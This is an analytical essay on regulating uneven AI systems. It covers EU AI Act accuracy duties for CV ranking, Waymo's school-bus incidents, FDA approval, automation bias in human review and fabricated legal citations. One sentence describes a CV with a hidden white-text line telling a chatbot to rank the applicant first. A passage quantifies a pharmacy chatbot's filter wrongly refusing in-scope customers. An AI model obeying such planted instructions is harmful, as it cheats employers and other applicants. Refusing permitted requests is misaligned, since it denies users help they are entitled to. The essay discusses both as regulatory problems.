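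## Legal duties of accuracy for a stated purpose

The EU's AI Act deals with ordinary errors mainly through its rules for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because the Act lists its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives scoring exams, assessing people for loans and sorting CVs as examples of high-risk uses. Providers of high-risk systems must make them accurate enough for a stated purpose, test them and declare how accurate they are.

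A duty of accuracy for a stated purpose suits uneven systems well in one respect. If an employer uses a chatbot to rank job applicants, the duty concerns how well it ranks them, and its ability to prove theorems is irrelevant. But somebody has to state the purpose, and a company that develops a general chatbot usually has no specific purpose in mind.

### From a purpose to a level of accuracy

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider has in mind, including the context and conditions. According to the definitions in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, the provider's advertising, instructions and technical documents all count as evidence of this purpose. A company that advertises a chatbot for use in hiring may therefore not escape the rules by excluding hiring in the small print. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable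 human behaviour.

Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the duties that depend on these definitions. Under Article 9, the provider must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It must also test the system before release, against metrics and thresholds it has set in advance. This is sensible because a provider that sees the results first can pick whichever measure makes its system look best.

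Article 10 addresses distribution shift by requiring test data to be sufficiently representative and to reflect the setting in which people will use the system. A test on the CVs of American programmers would probably not be enough for a tool that ranks nurses in Portugal.

Article 13 requires instructions for the organisations that use the system. The instructions must state the expected accuracy, how the provider measured it and which known or foreseeable circumstances could change it. "When appropriate", they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people.

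The European Commission's *Article 15* sets the central duty. It requires a system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, without giving a figure, and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. "Consistently" could mean that the system gives the same answer every time, or that it does not get worse over the years. The reference to the lifecycle suggests the second meaning, although Article 9 also requires tests to ensure consistent performance, and these could include repeated attempts. Neither meaning excludes errors that always affect the same cases, such as rejecting the same good applicant every time.

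### Later dates and missing standards

None of these duties applies yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have started for most listed uses.

| Type of system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
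| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market on the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that selling one unit before the relevant date exempts later units of the same type and model. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore escape the accuracy duties for years. Companies that build tools on general-purpose models often replace the model, so how long their exemption lasts depends on whether a new model counts as a significant change. It probably should, because a new model can fail on different cases even if its average score is higher.

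The main official reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. EU product law often states a requirement in general terms and leaves the detail to standards bodies. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and officially published, is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament research service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work. The others are still in development, so providers cannot yet look up what "appropriate" accuracy means for ranking CVs.

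The Commission proposed starting the duties only once standards and guidance were available, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The duties could therefore take effect before the accuracy standard is ready. Even a finished standard may well explain how to measure accuracy without setting a minimum, because the acceptable error rate depends so much on the use.

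### A supermarket ranks its applicants

Suppose a supermarket chain tells a general chatbot what kind of people it is looking for and has the chatbot rank 1,000 CVs. Recruiters then interview the top 200 applicants. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, but the provider is not always the company that developed the chatbot.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes that a change of purpose counts even if the original was a general-purpose system. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, gives the example of a bank that uses a general chatbot to rate the creditworthiness of someone living in the EU.

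| Situation | Who must declare the accuracy |
|---|---|
| The developer advertises its chatbot for ranking applicants | The developer |
| The developer excludes hiring, but the supermarket uses the chatbot for it anyway | The supermarket |
| A software company builds a ranking tool on the developer's model and sells it | The software company |

If the developer neither advertises the system for hiring nor excludes that use, the responsibilities are less clear. CERRE reports that the EU's AI Office is writing guidelines on them.

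A supermarket that becomes the provider will need the original provider's help, because it knows little about how the chatbot works. The 2026 amendment strengthened its claim to this help. The original provider must now share known limitations and failure modes and give the new provider access for testing, and authorities can fine it if it does not. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The software company is in a better position, because a separate rule requires it and the model's supplier to have a written agreement on information and access, and that rule has no such exception.

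The supermarket would also write the instructions for its own recruiters, and Article 13 gives applicants no right to see them. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, so the supermarket would assess its own system, and people outside the company might never see the declared accuracy figure unless an authority asked for it.

### What a declared figure conceals

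Article 10 largely settles which cases to test. They should resemble the supermarket's own applicants. Choosing how to measure accuracy is harder, because there is no established correct ranking of CVs to check the chatbot's against. The supermarket could compare the chatbot's choices with those of experienced recruiters, but a chatbot that shared the recruiters' prejudices would score well. It could wait to see how the people it hires perform in the job, but it would never learn which rejected applicants would have done well.

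Suppose the supermarket chooses the first method, and its recruiters read all 1,000 CVs and judge 200 applicants suitable. Suppose also that the chatbot often attaches dates to the wrong jobs when a CV has two columns. The figures in the table are invented.

| | One column | Two columns | All CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Suitable applicants | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Suitable but not in the top 200 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
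| Unsuitable but in the top 200 | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Correct decisions | 96.8% | 87.0% | 95.8% |
| Share of suitable applicants rejected | 5% | 60% | 10.5% |

The supermarket could truthfully declare that the chatbot is 95.8% accurate and that 89.5% of suitable applicants get an interview. Neither figure shows that a suitable applicant with a two-column CV is twelve times as likely to be rejected as one with an ordinary CV. Even a separate accuracy figure for each layout would hide most of the problem, because most applicants are unsuitable and the chatbot rejects nearly all of them correctly. For the same reason, picking 200 applicants at random would produce 68% correct decisions.

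The declared figure would also be a poor guide for other employers. At a design agency where 40% of applicants use a two-column layout, the same chatbot would reject about 27% of suitable applicants if its error rates for each layout stayed the same.

The law may require the supermarket to disclose the difference, depending on which kind of CV is affected. If the chatbot made these mistakes with people who had taken time off to raise children, the supermarket would have to check for the problem as a possible source of discrimination, and the instructions would probably have to give separate results for this group. People who use two-column CVs are not a group in any ordinary sense, but the layout could still count as a circumstance that affects accuracy. The supermarket would have to mention it only if it knew about the problem or could have foreseen it.

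A better rule would require providers to declare the results for the category where their system performed worst in testing, how many cases that category contained and which kind of error they counted. This would take little extra work once the provider had the test results. But a provider might test fewer categories to avoid reporting a poor result, so a standard would have to specify some of the categories.

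### Policy made for single-task systems

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) argues that policymakers designed most of their tools for systems with a single task, and that some of these tools work badly for general-purpose AI. For example, a New Mexico bill covered systems that generate content but required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind their outputs. That requirement makes sense for a credit-scoring program with a few dozen inputs but makes little sense for a chatbot.

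A general-purpose model is hard to test because it has no single task. Its performance also depends heavily on how others later fine-tune and prompt it, so Wang and colleagues conclude that tests of the model alone cannot adequately predict the harm from a particular use. Rules for the model itself can rely on little except technical properties such as training compute, so they cover many uses in little depth.

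General-purpose AI also raises legal problems, such as copyright in generated images, defamation and help with making weapons, that call for different experts. It involves more companies, too. The developer of a hiring program often works with its customers and can foresee most harms, while the developer of a general model often can't. Wang and colleagues see nothing wrong in principle with dividing duties among several companies, as Article 25 does, provided that someone is ultimately responsible. But they worry that fine-tuning changes the product, so a court may struggle to separate the original developer's contribution from everyone else's.

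One recommendation is that regulators generally target uses and consequences rather than techniques. The EU's law on genetically modified crops instead targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky.

Wang and colleagues would allow technical criteria such as compute thresholds only as a last resort, when rules based on use are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They also want regulators to examine the whole chain of events leading to a harm. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot still needs materials and a laboratory, and controls on these may remain effective even as models improve.

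The high-risk duties largely follow the recommendation to regulate uses, since they apply to a use, ranking applicants. In the supermarket's case, they also restore much of what makes single-task systems easier to test. The task is definite, the pool of applicants is known, and an outsider could repeat the test on the same CVs.

But the chatbot remains a general-purpose system even when the supermarket uses it for one task. A conventional hiring program might take in only fixed fields, such as qualifications and years of experience, whereas the chatbot reads whatever is in the document, which may include a line in white type telling it to rank this applicant first. Article 15 requires resilience against such manipulation, but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in the provisions on both subjects. The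 developer may also replace the model overnight, leaving the supermarket with test results for a system it no longer uses. Accuracy duties can still apply to general-purpose AI once someone specifies a purpose, but the provider has to test a wider range of inputs and repeat the tests more often.

### Too demanding or too narrow

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. The text of the amendment supports this description for the accuracy requirements. Smaller companies may document their systems in a simpler form, but Articles 9 and 15 are as demanding as before.

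Whether these duties are too demanding depends largely on the provider's size. If a recruiter needs five minutes to judge a CV, the supermarket's test takes 83 hours. An employer that receives only 1,000 applications a year would spend as long testing the chatbot as reading the applications, and would have to repeat some of the testing for each new model. For such an employer, the duties are close to a ban on adapting a chatbot in-house. A software company with 500 customers can spread the cost of testing across them, although it also has to check that its test cases resemble its customers' applicants.

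This result seems reasonable. The errors harm rejected applicants, who have no say in which system is used, and a small employer can still buy a tested tool or read the CVs itself.

*Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief, lists redundant documentation, high costs and unclear responsibilities among the criticisms of the Act. In a study with the same title, Hacker, Kilian and Costas propose more sector-specific rules. For recruitment, these could specify which errors count and which kinds of CV to test, so that each employer wouldn't have to work this out alone, though someone would still have to read the CVs.

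Other critics find the duties too vague to follow. According to White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), the Act leaves terms such as "sufficiently representative" unclear and does not explain whose intention determines what counts as misuse. The complaint about intention is weaker, because the definition of intended purpose refers to the provider's intention. But the vagueness of "sufficiently representative" is a real difficulty for the supermarket. A random sample of 100 CVs would represent its applicants fairly, but would contain only about two suitable people with two-column CVs. The chatbot would have a 16% chance of accepting both, even though it rejects 60% of such people. The supermarket could then declare in good faith that it had found no problem with this layout.

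Another criticism is that rules based on purpose leave general-purpose systems under-regulated. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) considers companies that fine-tune a general-purpose model without changing it enough to create a new one. Neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines state who must then ensure that the modified model complies. The original provider seems to remain responsible for a change it did not make. This gap would matter less if the supermarket fine-tuned the chatbot on its past hiring decisions, because the change of purpose already makes the supermarket responsible for the hiring system. But the underlying model's documentation might be out of date, and nobody would clearly be obliged to correct it.

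A more serious weakness is that developers are allowed to exclude high-risk uses. Article 9 requires only providers of high-risk systems to consider foreseeable misuse, so a developer that excludes hiring need not test its chatbot for that use under that article, even though any developer can foresee that office staff will paste CVs into it. The separate duties for general-purpose models are unlikely to fill this gap, because they do not address accuracy in one employer's hiring.

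CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* describes almost the same case, in which someone screens CVs with Microsoft's Copilot although the terms of use forbid it. A lawyer interviewed for the article warns of a potential "massive time bomb", because companies might become providers of high-risk systems without realising it. A supermarket in this position would be breaking the law unknowingly, and probably nobody would have tested the chatbot on CVs. Both groups of critics have a point here, because the law places heavy duties on an unaware supermarket and few on the developer, which knows most about the chatbot's failures.

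Developers can't test a chatbot for everything that customers might do with it, which is one reason to let them exclude uses. Another is that they would otherwise owe help to every customer who ignored their terms. But the exception could be narrower. A developer could still refuse access for testing but have to publish the failures it knows about, such as trouble with two-column documents. It already has this information, and employers who will use the chatbot despite the exclusion need it.

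Recruitment is on the Act's list, so someone has to declare an accuracy figure. But a person who asks a general chatbot about a sudden headache probably has no such protection if the developer does not offer the chatbot for medical use, even though the Oxford study found that this kind of advice can be dangerously wrong.

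## Approval limited to defined conditions of use

A regulator can also permit a system only in the conditions where its developer has shown that it works, and then monitor it there. This suits a system whose performance is uneven, because a weakness does little harm if nobody uses the system where the weakness matters. Regulators already treat automated vehicles and medical devices roughly this way.

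### Stating and enforcing a domain

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its driving system "is specifically designed to function", according to *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. The conditions can include places, weather, times of day and types of road. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, classes its robotaxis as Level 4. A Level 4 car does all of the driving without human help, but only within set limits, and must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

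The federal government doesn't approve cars before they go on the road, but California requires a permit for driverless ones. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a developer must state the domain in which its cars are designed to drive themselves and certify that they cannot do so outside it. It must list the conditions, such as bad weather, in which the cars can't operate reliably, and describe how they will react to those conditions. It must also submit a safety case, which sets out the evidence that the cars are safe, and drive at least 50,000 test miles throughout the domain. Some later changes to the permit require another 25,000.

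Monitoring continues after approval. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech.

A company can change its cars' domain quickly. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected flood water that might be impassable on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep 3,791 vehicles off faster roads where and when the risk of flooding was high. It could do this because it owned every car and the cars follow its maps.

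### The school buses

Waymo's safety record is very good on average. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports company figures showing 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers have, and 91% fewer with serious injuries. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives a newer company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of it, close to students who were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says there had probably been other incidents, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.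 By 24 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated 20 August. Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, so a car waiting behind or beside a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

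Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do, but Austin reported five more incidents in November, after the company said it had updated the software (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). In another incident, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin, according to the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents. The car messaged a remote assistant in Michigan to ask whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

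In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Later changes may have worked, but not every illegal pass leads to a citation.

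Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Five passed the same bus on 12 January, and School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's schools recorded thousands of violations that school year, the vast majority by people. These counts don't show whether people or robotaxis are more likely to pass a stopped bus, because Austin has far more human drivers. A fair comparison needs the number of times each encountered a stopped bus, which NHTSA asked Waymo to provide.

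### A bad boundary or a missed case

Waymo's crash statistics could not have revealed this problem, because none of the passes that led to the recall caused a crash. The required test miles would probably have missed it too. Twelve citations in about seven weeks, at two million miles a week, is roughly one per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a 50,000-mile test would have had about a 4% chance of producing one. The chance of seeing an illegal pass was higher, since some led to no citation. But a test before August 2025 would have used software without this defect.

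The original domain therefore seems reasonable. School buses are an ordinary part of city traffic, and the failure was a rare case within the domain that appeared after an update. Leaving the domain unchanged once the incidents were known is harder to defend. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when buses pick up and drop off students. The January incident happened at 7:55 on a Monday morning, so Waymo had evidently not adopted this limit in full. Doing so would have taken its cars off the road during some busy hours and probably prevented many of the incidents, though not those involving buses on other trips.

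Waymo did restrict where its cars could drive after they entered construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six such events in Phoenix in April 2026. Waymo then limited freeway driving until it had made changes. In May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to resume service on 25 June. Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November.

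Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway ban to Waymo's permit (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so most of its service could continue. To return to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026, in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

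A rule that keeps self-driving cars off freeways is easy to enforce because freeways are on the map, so a car can avoid them without having to recognise them. But a stopped school bus can appear on almost any street, and a rule that keeps cars away from stopped school buses works only if the cars can recognise the buses and respond correctly, which is the ability in doubt. Restricting where and when a system may operate is most useful when the dangerous condition can be identified in advance, or when it has a predictable proxy, such as the time of day.

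Restrictions can also cause deaths. If robotaxis have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, each trip that a restriction shifts to a human driver adds some risk. This argument is weaker for freeways, because Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, and its average crash rate is little evidence of how safe those rides are.

### Medical devices and planned changes

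The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical devices, including software, for an intended use, which covers what the device does, which patients it is for and who uses it. Intended purpose plays much the same role in EU law. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The authorisation covered its use with a particular camera in adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy.

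The evidence came from 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the setting where doctors would use the program. It detected the disease in about 87% of the patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in about 90% of the others. A hospital that buys such a device knows much better which patients and settings the figures apply to than one that relies on a chatbot's exam score. But many devices reach the market with less evidence, because the FDA can clear a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial.

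Software changes more often than most devices do. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test each one, and their risks and benefits. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it needs no new approval for those changes. For example, the maker of an eye-screening program might plan to add a second camera and commit to releasing the update only if the program still detects at least 87% of cases on 500 new photographs. Extending the program to a different disease would need a new application.

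Such a plan is a sensible way to handle updates that improve one thing and damage another, but it protects only against damage its tests can detect. If Waymo had needed a plan for its August 2025 release, a test with stopped school buses might have caught the defect. But to include that test, someone would have had to suspect that changing how the software predicts traffic could affect how the cars behave around school buses.

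General-purpose language models fit this system badly. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do, so a chatbot sold for general use usually falls outside the FDA's device rules, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. A product built on the same model and sold to diagnose headaches would normally be a device.

The FDA's advisers discussed devices based on generative AI in November 2024, and those for mental health in November 2025. By the second meeting, the agency had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on software that advises health professionals, if they can check the basis for the advice. This exemption did not cover software that advises patients directly. A company that wants to sell a medical chatbot to the public therefore faces device rules, while a company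 whose general chatbot gives similar answers may not.

### No map of requests

To approve a general chatbot for defined conditions, a regulator would first need a way to describe those conditions. It could divide requests by subject, language, type of user and type of input. Twenty subjects, ten languages, five types of user and four types of input would make 4,000 combinations. If each combination needed 300 tests without a failure, enough to show a failure rate below 1%, and an expert spent ten minutes on each test, the checking would take 200,000 hours, or about a hundred years of full-time work for one expert.

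Even then, another regulator could reasonably divide the requests differently. The combinations would also be so broad that a system could pass testing for "medicine, in English, from a patient, in text" and still fail on particular questions.

Nobody has a complete map of driving either. Waymo's maps did not prevent its cars from entering closed lanes, and no domain lists everything that can happen on a street. The difference between driving and chatbot use is partly one of degree, but users make it much larger. A robotaxi passenger can't steer the car onto a road the company has ruled out, while someone asking a chatbot for a soup recipe can mention chest pain in the next message, and the chatbot will answer unless something intervenes.

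A chatbot's failures are also harder to observe. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, so the district could count violations without relying on Waymo. A chatbot's provider may have a record of the conversation but never learn what happened to the user, and monitoring a domain is much less useful without that information.

### Narrower products, refusals and licences

A company can avoid some of these problems by building a narrower product. A symptom checker could ask a fixed series of questions and choose from a fixed list of recommendations, so the company could test it almost as thoroughly as an eye-screening program. But it would lose much of what makes a chatbot useful. A patient couldn't ask it to explain a hospital letter, or mention something the designers hadn't thought to ask about.

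Restricting what an agent can do may be more practical than restricting what it can discuss, because a shop can list the agent's possible actions but not every request customers might make. The shop can let the agent discuss anything with customers but have ordinary software block every refund above €50. A person then has to handle larger refunds, but the block works whatever the model produces, much as a closed road on Waymo's map does. These limits don't prevent bad advice, which can cause harm without the agent taking any action.

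Another option is to keep the general model and have it refuse requests outside its approved scope. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot receives 10,000 requests a day, 5% of them out of scope. A filter that stops 95% of the out-of-scope requests and 3% of the rest will refuse 475 requests correctly and 285 by mistake, and will miss 25 that it should have refused. More than a third of the refusals would therefore be mistakes. A stricter filter would miss fewer out-of-scope requests but refuse more customers whose questions are in scope.

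Refusing isn't always safe. Paoletto mentions that Waymo's cars stopped at intersections during a power outage, where a stationary car can be a hazard. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a sudden severe headache may delay treatment, so it should at least tell the user how to get emergency help.

A government could also license systems for use only by certain professions, such as allowing only doctors to use a chatbot for diagnosis. Doctors can examine the patient, and they know which details to give the chatbot, which many participants in the Oxford symptom study did not. Everyone else would lose access, including people who can't afford a doctor or would have to wait weeks for one. Judging by that study, the loss might have been small with the models of 2024, but it would be larger if current models help the public more. Providers would also have to check who their users are, and the model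 could still fail on an unusual case when a doctor uses it.

Licensing by task comes closest to what the FDA does. A company would choose a task, such as advising adults with headaches whether to seek emergency care, and test its product with real patients before selling it. These tests would produce much better evidence than a general benchmark. But each approval takes time and money, so companies would probably apply first for common tasks in widely spoken languages, and patients with rare diseases might wait years. If general chatbots were still allowed to answer the same questions, many people would use those instead.

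The approach therefore transfers better to products built on a general-purpose model than to the model itself. The approval would have to cover a fixed version of the model, its instructions and its tools. A small company that sells a headache adviser usually can't control when its supplier changes or withdraws a model, so it would need a contract that keeps the approved version available, or a change plan with tests it can afford to repeat for each new version. Either would leave customers with an older model for a while, even when the newer one is better on average.

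## Human review and liability for failures that are hard to foresee

Since nobody can test a general-purpose system for every use, lawmakers often require a person to watch over it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. For recruitment and credit scoring, these duties and the other high-risk rules start in December 2027.

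Human review depends on a competent person noticing when the system is wrong. Legislators had some doubts about this, as Article 14 shows by mentioning automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Its remedy is for the overseer to remain aware of the tendency.

AI systems that perform unevenly are especially hard to oversee. Their errors can be rare, so reviewers get little practice at spotting them. The wrong answers are as fluent as the right ones, and they often concern easy points, which experienced reviewers tend to skip.

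Suppose a system makes mistakes in 5% of a tax office's letters and a reviewer catches 80% of them, so 1% of letters go out with mistakes. A newer version makes mistakes in only 1% of letters, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches only 20% of them. Then 0.8% of letters still go out with mistakes, even though the new system makes one-fifth as many. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers' attention falls this far.

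### Doctors with bad advice

NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial that tests the premise almost directly. The participants were 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, so they were probably better prepared than most overseers will be. Each received six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted clinically significant errors into the other group's.

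The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although about 30% of the participants never consulted ChatGPT. In a trial this small, a difference usually has to be fairly large to reach statistical significance. But the trial compares bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show that the physicians would have done better with no advice.

An earlier mammogram experiment better shows how large the effect can be. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

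| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy a product with that error rate, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare errors.

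Developers could add explanations or sources to show reviewers what an answer is based on, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. People also defer to a system more when its output is harder to check.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied the effect of cited sources by asking 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches and cites medical literature. After judging whether the cited sources supported CORA's answer, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With CORA's help, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers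 to wrong ones.

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians were sensible to pay attention to the sources, because CORA was right 93% of the time when most physicians who rated a question found a supporting source, and 66% of the time otherwise. But relying on sources also led them to give up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong one. The numbers are small, and the sources were not assigned at random. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

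### Where review worked

Review by specialists can work much better than the mammogram experiment suggests. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI system. The system's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. The researchers counted only 12 observations in which a pathologist did harm by adopting a wrong prediction, about one for every ten wrong predictions. The system improved pathologists' diagnoses more often than it worsened them.

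This is evidence that people sometimes catch rare errors. But the pathologists were doing their usual work and could form their own opinion from the tissue. A manager who reads only a chatbot's summary of a document has nothing to compare the summary with.

Seniority may help as well. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, found that more senior residents were much less susceptible to automation bias, though it involved only about 20 residents. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes, but this doesn't show that they would have noticed a mistake.

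Human review therefore seems most dependable when reviewers have the original material and the skill to judge it themselves. Asking them to record an opinion before they see the system's should also help, but it uses up much of the time the system was meant to save.

A regulator could ask for evidence that a particular review arrangement works. An employer could insert 100 known errors into the normal flow of work and count how many the reviewers catch, as airports test their screeners with images of weapons. If the reviewers catch 60, the true rate at which they catch such errors is probably between 50% and 70%. The employer would have to remove the missed errors before they did damage, and the test would cover only kinds of error that somebody had thought of. Still, it would be better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate.

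### Fabricated citations

Case citations should be an easy test of human review, because a lawyer can check in a few minutes whether a case exists. In 2023, two lawyers in New York filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

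More cases followed even after this one became famous. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a worldwide database of decisions about such material. The counts in the table come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and Vaquill (2026), a vendor of legal software.

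| Date | Cases in the database | New cases per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

American courts account for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases. The rate of new cases seems to have levelled off at about five a day, even though more lawyers now use AI. Hicks mentions a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Perhaps each use now leads to fewer fake citations. But courts take time to decide, and some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet.

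The true number of fabricated citations must be higher. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, so it omits fabrications that nobody noticed. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which also includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October 2026.

Courts have mostly held the person who filed the document responsible. They have often fined lawyers between $1,000 and $10,000. After finding fictitious citations and holdings in three filings, a federal judge barred a lawyer from representing his clients and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities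 they cite exist.

A rule that places the duty on the professional is simple to apply. The judge doesn't have to find out how the model works or which company trained it, and the lawyer could have easily prevented the error. But most cases in the database involve people who represent themselves. They have no licence to lose, and they often use AI because they can't get a lawyer.

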